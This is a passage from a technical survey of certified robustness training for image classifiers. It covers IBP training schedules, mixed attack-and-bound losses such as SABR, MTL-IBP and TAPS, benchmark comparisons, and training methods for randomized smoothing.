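Other benchmarks improved without extra epochs. At 2/255, both groups trained for 160 epochs, yet the certified accuracy of IBP training rose from 52.85% to 55.99%. Verifying the newer network with IBP alone gives 54.22%, so the stronger verifier accounts for 1.77 points of the gain, and the other 1.37 come from tuning, implementation and chance. On MNIST at 0.3, both groups trained for 70 epochs. The earlier result was 93.10%, and Mao and colleagues obtained 93.18% with the old settings in their own code and 93.80% after tuning.

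The TinyImageNet results are harder to interpret. Certified accuracy rose from 17.64% after 80 epochs to an average of 19.87% after 160, but Mao and colleagues reached only 19.04% without an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights. The penalty therefore accounts for about 0.8 points of the gain. The remaining 1.4 points could come from the longer schedule, the verifier or a small change to the network.

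For plain IBP at 8/255, then, there is little reason to go beyond 160 epochs before tuning κ and the training radius.

### What convergence theory proves

No theorem gives the number of epochs a practical network needs. The closest result is by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They proved that, under certain conditions, IBP training reaches zero robust training error, which means the interval bounds certify the correct class for every training input.

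The theorem covers a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons and two output classes. Training starts from normally distributed random weights, changes only the hidden layer, and minimises a logistic loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each input coordinate lies between ε and 1, and no input is too close to zero. Perturbations of size ε cannot make any two training inputs parallel (differing only in length).

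The hidden layer must also be wide enough and the radius small enough. For n training inputs with d coordinates each, one of the two upper limits on ε is proportional to

δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 n³),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The quantity λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how the training inputs affect the gradients of the initial network. If all the conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the training error converges to zero at a linear rate, which in this context means exponentially fast.

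CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so the denominator in the theorem's limit on the radius is about 6.5 × 10²². The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but for any plausible value the limit is many orders of magnitude below 8/255. Above the limit, the proof fails however wide the network is. Comparable proofs for ordinary training do not have this restriction, and Wang and colleagues see it as a possible limitation of IBP training. In practice, IBP training often succeeds at larger radii, which the theorem does not rule out.

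The theorem also assumes a fixed radius throughout training and infinitely small steps, so it doesn't cover the ramp, the learning rate or the number of epochs. It therefore can't be used to set the schedule, though it does support the general observation that small radii are easier.

### A plan for 160 epochs, and the same plan cut to 70

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a limit of 160 epochs, the best-documented starting point is the improved IBP method of Shi and colleagues. It uses CNN-7 with batch normalisation after every hidden layer, their initialisation, and both regularisers with an initial weight of 0.5. It trains with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0005 in batches of 128 images, and scales gradients with a norm above 10 down to a norm of 10. The training radius is 8/255 and κ is 0.

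| Stage | 160-epoch plan | 70-epoch plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clean phase | Epoch 1 | Epoch 1 |
| Ramp, slow start | 2–21 | 2–6 |
| Ramp, linear part | 22–81 | 7–21 |
| Full radius, learning rate 0.0005 | 82–120 | 22–50 |
| Full radius, learning rate 0.0001 | 121–140 | 51–60 |
| Full radius, learning rate 0.00002 | 141–160 | 61–70 |
| Expected certified accuracy | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Expected clean accuracy | 48.3% | 43.4% |
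| Time on one RTX 2080 Ti | 2.6 hours | 1.1 hours |

Cutting the plan to 70 epochs saves 58% of the time but lowers certified accuracy by about 3.2 points and clean accuracy by about 4.9 points. Both drops are around ten times the standard deviation between seeds, so a lucky seed will not make up for them. The 70-epoch plan is still useful for finding bugs and ruling out bad settings.

The 70-epoch plan shortens the ramp more than the rest of the run. Scaling every phase in proportion would give roughly 1+35+34 epochs, with learning-rate cuts after epochs 52 and 61. The long ramps in the search by Kaulen and colleagues make the proportional split worth trying, but no published result shows whether it would do better.

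If clean accuracy matters more, a sensible second run would lower κ from 0.7 to 0.5 over the ramp. The closest configuration in the search reached 56.87% clean and 32.83% certified accuracy with 260 epochs and a 129-epoch ramp. Scaled to a 160-epoch run, that ramp would last about 79 epochs, and the shorter run will probably score somewhat lower.

### Signs of failure and how to check for them

If a schedule's only fault is that it is too short, the network works but has not finished learning. Certified accuracy at the target radius is similarly low on training and held-out images, and the interval loss on the training images is still falling when the learning rate drops. The remedy is a new run with a longer ramp and final phase. The other failures below can occur with a schedule of any length, and most are visible by the end of the ramp, early enough to stop the run.

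The check for exploding interval widths is to record the average interval width before each ReLU and divide it by the width at the input, which removes the direct effect of the rising ε. Very large ratios are normal at first. Even with the recommended initialisation and full batch normalisation, the last layer's intervals in the CNN-7 of Shi and colleagues were about 76,000 times as wide as the input's in the fourth epoch. A ratio that keeps climbing through the ramp is a warning. The first things to inspect are the initialisation and the normalisation of the hidden fully connected layer, then the steepness of the ramp.

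The share of inactive neurons, meaning those whose upper bound is zero or less, is worth tracking. It ended the 160-epoch runs at about 76% with full batch normalisation and 91% without it, and Shi and colleagues found more inactive neurons after shorter ramps. A share near 90% therefore suggests missing normalisation or a ramp that is too short. It helps to count separately the neurons that are inactive for every training image, because they are the real loss of capacity.

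A constant classifier that gives all ten classes equal scores assigns each a probability of 0.1, so its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.1 = ln 10, or about 2.303. For the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, the loss is 5.298. The classifier's output intervals have zero width, so its interval loss is the same at every radius. When the bounds are loose, the optimiser can move towards such a classifier to reduce the loss. If the lower bound on each of the nine margins is −5, for instance, the interval loss is ln(1 + 9e⁵), or about 7.2, and the optimiser can reduce it to 2.3 by making the network ignore its input.

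A working network can also pass through an interval loss near 2.3, so identifying a collapse requires checking the clean loss and the predictions. In a collapsed network, the clean loss is also close to 2.3, accuracy is about 10%, and nearly all images receive the same class. Restarting with a slower ramp or a larger starting κ is more promising than waiting for the network to recover.

A network is overfitting if its certified accuracy is much higher on the training images than on held-out ones, and more epochs may widen the gap. Mao and colleagues often saw this with settings from earlier papers, and increased the L1 penalty until the two accuracies roughly matched. The right penalty weight depends on the radius. For IBP on CIFAR-10, a weight of 10⁻⁶ raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99% at 2/255, but lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36% at 8/255. The held-out images should come from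 the training set so that the test set isn't used for tuning.

**Mishandled batch-normalisation statistics.** Mao and colleagues found two faults in existing code. One arises with gradient accumulation, which saves memory by splitting a batch into parts and adding up their gradients before updating the weights. If the code normalises each part with its own mean and standard deviation, the statistics become noisier. For example, splitting 128 images into four parts of 32 doubles the typical error of the mean. They fix this by computing the statistics for the whole batch first, which takes only one extra forward pass.

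The other fault is that the batch normalisation statistics change within a single update. Typically, the code runs the attack and computes the robust loss with running averages from earlier batches, but computes the clean loss with statistics from the current batch. The two losses are then computed on slightly different networks, which prevents training with a mixture of them. Mao and colleagues set the statistics once per batch and use them for the attack and both losses. For testing, they recompute the statistics over the whole training set, because running averages lag behind the weights.

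Two quick tests can expose these faults. First, a batch should give the same gradient, up to rounding error, whether it is processed whole or in parts, as long as the weights and images are the same and there is no random augmentation. Second, the interval loss should equal the clean loss at ε = 0, where every interval has zero width.

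## Losses that mix attacks with interval bounds

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, losses that combine an attack with interval bounds raise clean accuracy by about 11 points and certified accuracy by about 8 points over plain IBP with the same 160-epoch schedule. At 8/255 they raise clean accuracy but leave certified accuracy almost unchanged. Each epoch takes between about 15% longer and nine times as long, and at small radii the trained network needs complete verification.

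These losses lie between the loss at an attacked input and the loss from the IBP bounds, the two ends of the bracket from the first section. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α moves it continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1, and the loss never decreases as α increases. They argue that this adjustability matters more than the exact form of the loss.

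### SABR: a small box around an attacked point

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds for only a small part of the allowed region. SABR handles each training image in four steps.

1. A PGD attack searches the full radius ε for a harmful input.
2. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, fixes the half-width of a small box, τ = λε.
3. The attacked input becomes the centre of the box. If the box would stick out of the allowed region, the centre moves inwards until every coordinate is within ε − τ of the original image.
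4. IBP bounds the margins over the small box, and the loss uses those bounds.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, the input is (0.6, 0.5), ε is 0.1, and the attack finds (0.6, 0.4). With λ = 0.4, τ is 0.04, so the centre of the box can move at most 0.06 from the input, and it moves to (0.6, 0.44). The box then covers x₁ from 0.56 to 0.64 and x₂ from 0.40 to 0.48. IBP gives h₁ between 0.96 and 1.12 and h₂ between 0.08 and 0.24. The lower bound on the margin is 0.96 − 0.24 − 0.7 = 0.02, and the loss is 0.683, which is between the attack loss of 0.644 and the full IBP loss of 0.744.

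In a deeper network, shrinking the box has a larger effect than this example suggests. Most ReLU neurons in a certified network are inactive. A narrow interval around an inactive neuron's value usually stays below zero, so it has no width after the ReLU, while a wide one extends above zero and keeps some width. Müller and colleagues proved that when the interval centres are more often negative than positive, the average width after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the width before it. Shrinking the box to a tenth of its width therefore leaves, on average, less than a tenth of the width after the ReLU, and this extra reduction can compound over several layers.

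Müller and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the worst-case margin into the margin at the centre of the box and the half-width of the output interval. The optimiser can lower the loss by improving either one. A smaller box reduces the half-width, so lowering the loss depends more on classifying the attacked image correctly and less on narrowing the intervals.

### MTL-IBP and CC-IBP: weighted averages

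MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, needs no small box. Its loss is

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.

With α = 0.4, the MTL-IBP loss in the example is 0.6 × 0.644 + 0.4 × 0.744 = 0.684. CC-IBP instead averages the margins before computing the loss. The attacked margin is 0.1 and the IBP bound is −0.1, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the loss is 0.683. Because cross-entropy is convex, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss at the same α.

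CC-IBP and SABR agree exactly in this example because the width of the small box is still proportional to λ at the output. They generally differ in deeper networks. A third variant, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses.

AdvIBP (Fan and Li, 2021), which predates MTL-IBP, also trained on both losses but used a complex optimiser to balance them. As a baseline at 8/255, Fan and Li tried a plain average with α = 0.5, and IBP certified only 26.22% of the test images. De Palma and colleagues reached about 34.6% with the same formula and α. They attribute the difference to the initialisation and regularisers of Shi and colleagues, so the mixed losses depend on these improvements to plain IBP training.

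### TAPS and STAPS: bounds first, then an attack

IBP's error grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which limits this error by using IBP only for the first layers. IBP computes a box that contains every possible output of those layers, and an attack then searches the box for the point that produces the worst output from the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the range of values and the attack underestimates how bad that output can be, so the two errors partly cancel.

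TAPS runs the attack once for each class. A single attack on the cross-entropy loss can end at a point that the network still classifies correctly, even when an attack aimed at a particular wrong class would find an error. TAPS then combines the worst margin for each class into one loss.

Training the first layers this way requires knowing how the attacked point moves when the edges of the box move. The attack doesn't provide a useful derivative, so TAPS substitutes an artificial one. For each coordinate, the derivative with respect to the lower edge is 1 when the attacked point is on that edge, falls steadily to 0 as the point moves to the middle of the interval, and stays at 0 beyond it. The derivative with respect to the upper edge is the mirror image. The final loss is the product of the TAPS loss and the IBP loss.

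TAPS does not improve on IBP in the two-neuron network. Only a linear layer remains after the hidden layer, so the worst point in the box gives a margin of −0.1, the same as the IBP bound. TAPS can improve on IBP only when at least one nonlinear layer follows the split.

STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box instead of the full region.

### Why a loss below the worst case can help

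Any of these losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Suppose the attack in the example stops too early, at (0.6, 0.45), where the loss is 0.598. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 then gives 0.613, and SABR with λ = 0.1 gives 0.616. Both are below the true worst case of 0.644, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust.

A verifier proves robustness after training, so the training loss does not have to. An IBP loss penalises the network for errors in the bounds as well as for real weaknesses, and the network can reduce those errors only by giving up some of its freedom to fit the data. A mixed loss reduces the penalty for errors in the bounds. The resulting network may be robust on many images for which IBP can't prove it, but a stronger verifier can.

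At a radius of 2/255, complete verification is essential for an MTL-IBP network because IBP alone certifies hardly any images. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues certified 34.64% of the test images with IBP and only 35.44% with complete verification, so a user with little compute could skip complete verification at that radius.

Complete verifiers split the problem according to whether each unstable neuron is on or off, so they have more work to do when more neurons are unstable. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, Mao and colleagues estimated that 1.5% to 3.4% of neurons were unstable in their MTL-IBP network and 1.0% to 1.3% in their IBP network. At the same radius, Kaulen and colleagues needed an average verification time of 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP networks and 7 seconds for IBP networks. At 8/255, the averages were 12 and 14 seconds.

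How far to relax the loss depends on the perturbation radius. At radii of 2/255 and 8/255, Mao and colleagues used α = 0.01 and 0.5 for MTL-IBP, and λ = 0.1 and 0.7 for SABR, respectively. The interval term can affect the loss even when α is 0.01, because it can be very large. If IBP's lower bound on a margin is −100, the IBP loss is at least 100 and adds at least 1 to the total.

At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP depart further from a true bound. SABR multiplies the intervals by 0.8 at every ReLU, and MTL-IBP runs the attack at twice the test radius. The larger radius can push the loss above the true worst case at 2/255 instead of below it.

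Approximating the worst-case loss more closely does not reliably produce a better network. On a small convolutional network, SABR's average error in estimating this loss was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* attributes TAPS's success to this precision. However, De Palma and colleagues varied α and found that the most accurate approximation often did not give the best trade-off. On the benchmark at 2/255, TAPS's certified accuracy is 2.3 points lower than SABR's, which also counts against precision as the main explanation.

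### Extra passes per batch and measured times

Let T be the time for an ordinary forward and backward pass on one batch, M the total number of attack steps including restarts, K the number of classes, and t the part of T spent in the layers before the TAPS split. Mao and colleagues give the following computation times per batch and the training times they measured on CIFAR-10. They used different graphics cards for the two radii, so the training times are comparable only within a column.

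| Method | Cost per batch | Training time, 2/255 | Training time, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 12,000 s | 11,000 s |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | 27,000 s | 21,000 s |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 24,000 s | 41,000 s |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 36,000 s | 22,000 s |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 110,000 s | 33,000 s |
| STAPS | TAPS cost + (M + 1)T | 45,000 s | 99,000 s |

A single-step attack adds one pass to IBP's two. TAPS can add far more, because it repeats the attack for every class. With ten classes, ten attack steps and a fifth of the computation after the split, the cost is 2 × 0.8T + 10 × 11 × 0.2T, or 23.6T. The cost therefore depends heavily on where the network is split. At 2/255, the tuned TAPS network had five ReLU layers after the split, and training took nine times as long as IBP. At 8/255, it had one ReLU layer after the split, and training took three times as long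 as IBP.

The measured differences are smaller than the formulas imply. With ten attack steps and three restarts at 8/255, SABR should have been 16 times as slow as IBP, but it was 3.7 times as slow.

The easiest way to control how much computation MTL-IBP needs is to change the number of attack steps. De Palma and colleagues compared no attack, a single-step attack and an eight-step attack on CIFAR-10. When they used no attack, they replaced the attacked image with the unaltered one and raised α to keep the network verifiable.

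| Radius | Attack | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 81.22% | 36.09% | 9,330 s |
| 2/255 | One step | 79.70% | 62.67% | 10,800 s |
| 2/255 | Eight steps | 80.11% | 63.24% | 17,600 s |
| 8/255 | None | 55.62% | 33.62% | 14,400 s |
| 8/255 | One step | 53.35% | 35.44% | 17,000 s |
| 8/255 | Eight steps | 53.30% | 35.19% | 28,300 s |

One attack step is enough at 8/255. At 2/255, using eight steps instead of one adds about half a point of certified accuracy but takes 63% more time. Mao and colleagues likewise found that extra steps lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy everywhere except at 2/255. They suggest that weak attacks work well here because certified networks have few unstable neurons, which makes the loss around each image smoother and the point with the highest loss easier to find.

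The runs without an attack use the same mixture of clean and interval loss as IBP with a constant κ. Comparing against them at 2/255 probably overstates the attack's benefit, since Kaulen and colleagues reached 75.26% clean and 54.29% certified accuracy by tuning that mixture. Their certified accuracy is still well below the 62.67% reached with a single attack step.

### Accuracy after the same number of epochs

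The *CTBENCH* comparison is the best test of the losses themselves because every method used the same network and schedule (160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255). Mao and colleagues tuned each method mainly for certified accuracy and checked all the networks with MN-BaB.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
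| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by 11.3 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of certified accuracy, far more than the variation between seeds. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher, but its certified accuracy is just 0.13 points higher. Over three seeds, the certified averages were 35.23% and 34.99%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28, so the two methods are indistinguishable in certified accuracy.

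The other benchmarks follow the same pattern. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP reached 35.97% clean and 27.73% certified accuracy, compared with 26.77% and 19.82% for IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, all six methods certified between 93.64% and 93.95%. Earlier papers had reported that IBP's certified error on this MNIST benchmark was 8% higher than the best newer method's, and proper tuning reduced the gap to 2.5%.

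The most likely reason for the difference between radii is that a mixed loss gains certified accuracy only if a stronger verifier can make up for the looser bounds, which it usually can at 2/255. At 8/255, the verifier has to cover a much larger region around each image, and De Palma and colleagues note that splitting neurons into cases works less well. Training then has to keep the network close to what IBP can certify, which brings back most of IBP's restrictions.

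Mao and colleagues measured propagation tightness, the ratio of exact to IBP interval width, and their results fit this account. At small radii, the networks with the lowest tightness always had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii, all the networks had much higher tightness, and lowering it did not reliably improve certified accuracy.

A better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of these networks only slightly at 8/255. Attacks failed on 36.02% of the test images for the MTL-IBP network, and MN-BaB had already certified 35.41%, so at most 0.61 points remained. At 2/255 the gap was 3.28 points. More robust networks exist at 8/255. A network trained with EDAC, an adversarial training method, withstood attacks on 42.48% of the images and had 78.95% clean accuracy, but MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

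### How retuning changed the ranking

Kaulen and colleagues conclude from their search over settings that recent advances are smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at large radii. The table compares the *CTBENCH* results with one configuration from each of their Pareto fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark and method | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
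|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
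| CIFAR-10, 8/255: MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

After retuning, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in clean accuracy at 8/255 shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.6, with nearly equal certified accuracy. Most of its apparent advantage at this radius came from comparing it with an IBP baseline that lacked a well-tuned share of clean loss. MTL-IBP still leads IBP at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

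CROWN-IBP improved most at 2/255, where MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy fell by half, to 3.6 points. Part of CROWN-IBP's gain may come from turning off loss fusion, which Mao and colleagues had used.

SABR's improvement on TinyImageNet shows that a narrow hyperparameter search can greatly understate a method's accuracy. Mao and colleagues mostly kept λ at the value from earlier work and tried only larger ones, ending at 0.4. Kaulen and colleagues settled on values of 0.001 to 0.002 in their search, and SABR gained 10 points of clean accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's best α on this dataset was also about 0.001, so both methods came close to adversarial training with a small interval penalty.

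The two leading methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, suit different priorities at small radii. On TinyImageNet, SABR can reach 42.10% clean accuracy with 27.42% certified, while MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% clean with 30.67% certified. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. SABR reaches 81.96% clean accuracy with 64.11% certified, and MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy, 64.61%, is 0.12 points above SABR's highest.

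All four methods appear on the combined front at 8/255. IBP and CROWN-IBP lead where clean accuracy is highest. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 35.74%, but its lead over IBP's best, 35.35%, is smaller than the half point that Kaulen and colleagues require. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP performed much like MTL-IBP. At 2/255, CC-IBP was slightly ahead at high clean accuracies and Exp-IBP slightly behind overall.

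### Fewer epochs or faster epochs

These results all compare networks after equal training, so they don't show that a mixed loss needs fewer epochs than IBP to reach a target that both can meet. Mixed losses have, however, met some targets that IBP has not. MTL-IBP reaches at least 75% clean and 60% certified accuracy at 2/255 within 160 epochs, while the best certified accuracy on the IBP front is 55.99%.

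The same number of epochs takes longer with MTL-IBP than with IBP. In the *CTBENCH* runs at 2/255, an MTL-IBP epoch took about 225 seconds and an IBP epoch about 75, so 160 epochs of MTL-IBP took about as long as 480 of IBP would. Nobody has published that 480-epoch run with current techniques. The longer run seems unlikely to close a gap of 8 points, because 80 extra epochs improved IBP by about half a point at 8/255.

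At 8/255, the case for a mixed loss is weaker. The improved IBP of Shi and colleagues meets the example target from the second section in 160 epochs, and an MTL-IBP epoch took twice as long as an IBP epoch in *CTBENCH*. Someone with little compute should first tune the share of clean loss in IBP, and try MTL-IBP with a single-step attack only if clean accuracy is still too low.

Reducing the attack from eight steps to one shortens each MTL-IBP epoch by about 40% without changing the number of epochs.

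### ForwAbs, a substitute for the IBP loss

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, replaced the IBP loss itself with a regulariser, ForwAbs, that imitates its effect and takes as much computation as a single evaluation of the network. They add ForwAbs to the loss in adversarial training with single-step attacks.

ForwAbs is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks stays robust to them, but its accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero. Networks trained against stronger attacks tend to have a lower IBP loss, which suggested that lowering this loss directly might protect a network trained on weaker attacks. ForwAbs prevented the collapse and improved robustness with much less overhead than the mixed losses.

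These gains are in empirical resistance to attacks, and De Palma, Durand and colleagues do not present ForwAbs as a way to raise certified accuracy. Whether ForwAbs could replace the interval term in MTL-IBP is an open question. SingleProp lost certified accuracy by replacing IBP's two passes with one, which is a reason for caution.

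## Training for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over a base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of it. Training only has to make the base classifier label noisy images correctly and consistently, and needs no interval bounds or verifier. The simplest method takes about as long per epoch as ordinary training, but the methods that give larger certified radii can take dozens of times longer. All radii in this section are in the ℓ2 norm.

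### Why the base classifier needs noisy training images

The noise moves an image much further than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, while the certified radii are mostly below 2. Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy and natural images therefore hardly overlap, and that a network trained only on natural images may not classify noisy ones correctly.

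*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares smoothed networks trained with and without noise, at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, training with noise raised certified accuracy from 8.4% to 63.4% at radius 0 and from 0.8% to 41.4% at radius 0.5. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0 from 0.4% to 56.5%. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy, counting an image as an error if no class provably wins more than half the vote.

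Plain noise training adds fresh Gaussian noise to each image, keeps the label and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. Each image still needs one forward and one backward pass, and drawing the noise takes very little time. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) say in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* that it adds little to no overhead compared with standard training.

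### How the radius grows with the top-class probability

Certification usually assumes that the runner-up class has all the remaining probability, 1 − pA, where pA is the probability of the top class under noise. The radius formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

| pA | Radius, σ = 0.25 | Radius, σ = 0.5 | Radius, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
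| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

At σ = 0.5, raising pA from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.22 to the radius, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 0.52. Training can therefore enlarge the radius at a fixed σ by making the votes closer to unanimous. A larger σ also gives a larger radius for the same pA, but heavier noise makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

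The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image this way. At that rate the whole test set would take about 42 hours, so many papers certify only 500 images. Better statistical methods can shorten certification, from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds per image in one of Lin and colleagues' tests, but they don't change how long training takes.

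### SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier

SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues, 2019) applies adversarial training to the vote instead of to single predictions. Vote counts give no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually changes no votes, so SmoothAdv uses the average probability that the network gives the correct class. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step procedure for each training image.

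1. Add m different noise vectors to the image to make m noisy copies.
2. Average the probability of the correct class over the copies. The loss is −ln of this average.
3. Run a PGD attack of T steps on the image to raise this loss.
4. Update the weights so that the network classifies noisy copies of the attacked image correctly.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm changes the loss. If the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another, the average probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two copies' losses instead gives 1.20, nearly all of it from the second copy, although the certificate depends on the overall vote.

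Each of the T attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass on all m copies of an image, and so does the weight update. Training therefore takes (T + 1)m forward-backward passes per image, compared with one for plain noise training. With two steps and eight copies, that is 24 passes.

### MACER penalises small radii

MACER, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no attack. It estimates the certified radius of each training image and adds a penalty if the radius is too small:

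loss = −ln p + λ · max(0, R* − R).

Here p is the average probability of the correct class over the noisy copies, R is the radius that the smoothing formula gives for the average probabilities, and R* is a target radius. The weight λ balances accuracy against robustness. The second term, a hinge loss, applies only to images whose averaged prediction is correct, since a larger radius around a wrong prediction has no value.

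With σ = 0.5 and R* = 2, an image with average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two classes has an estimated radius of 0.64, so the penalty is 1.36λ. Raising the probability of the correct class to 0.99 reduces the penalty to 0.84λ. MACER normally uses 16 noisy copies per image and trains for 440 epochs on CIFAR-10.

### Consistency regularisation and SmoothMix

Consistency regularisation, from Jeong and Shin (2020), adds a term to plain noise training that penalises disagreement between noisy copies of the same image. The term is

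λ · (average of KL(f̂ ‖ f)) + η · H(f̂),

where f is the network's vector of class probabilities for one copy and f̂ is the average of these vectors. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. H is the entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. The first part makes the copies agree, and the second discourages agreement on an undecided answer.

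Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another. The average is 0.7, and the divergences are 0.154 and 0.082. Their mean is 0.118, so the first part of the regulariser is 0.118λ. It would be zero if both copies gave 0.7. Two copies are enough in practice, so an epoch needs about twice as many passes as an epoch of plain noise training. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this regulariser for training because it was the fastest of the competitive methods.

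SmoothMix (Jeong et al., 2021) first attacks the smoothed classifier. It then trains on linear mixtures of the original and attacked images to reduce overconfident predictions along the direction of the attack.

Liu and colleagues compared all four methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, a 110-layer network, using 500 test images. Each cell gives the average certified radius (ACR), then clean accuracy. AdvMacer is their own combination of SmoothAdv and MACER.

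| Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.541 / 74.2% | 0.735 / 56.4% | 0.758 / 45.8% |
| MACER | 0.518 / 79.4% | 0.682 / 63.4% | 0.768 / 42.4% |
| Consistency | 0.535 / 78.4% | 0.701 / 64.6% | 0.719 / 45.8% |
| SmoothMix | 0.545 / 76.0% | 0.685 / 63.8% | 0.626 / 48.4% |
| AdvMacer | 0.554 / 76.0% | 0.742 / 58.4% | 0.794 / 47.6% |

At σ = 0.5, all the special losses give a higher ACR than the 0.56 that plain noise training reached in the 2024 paper criticising ACR.

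Small differences in the table mean little, because with 500 images the standard error of a clean accuracy near 76% is about 1.9 points. Vaishnavi and colleagues certified the full test set at σ = 0.25 and found ACRs of 0.547 for SmoothAdv, 0.531 for MACER and 0.550 for SmoothMix. Their MACER figure is 0.013 higher than Liu and colleagues' figure, a gap as large as AdvMacer's lead over SmoothAdv at this noise level.

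At σ = 0.5, the difference in clean accuracy between SmoothAdv and consistency regularisation is much larger, at 8.2 points, while the ACR of consistency regularisation is only 0.034 lower. When the budget is limited, consistency regularisation is the natural method to try next after plain noise training.

### Why epoch counts hide most of the cost

To motivate a faster method that learns from a robust teacher, Vaishnavi and colleagues measured how long three of these methods took to train ResNet110 to convergence on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv took 46.20 times as long as standard training, MACER 20.86 times and SmoothMix 4.97 times.

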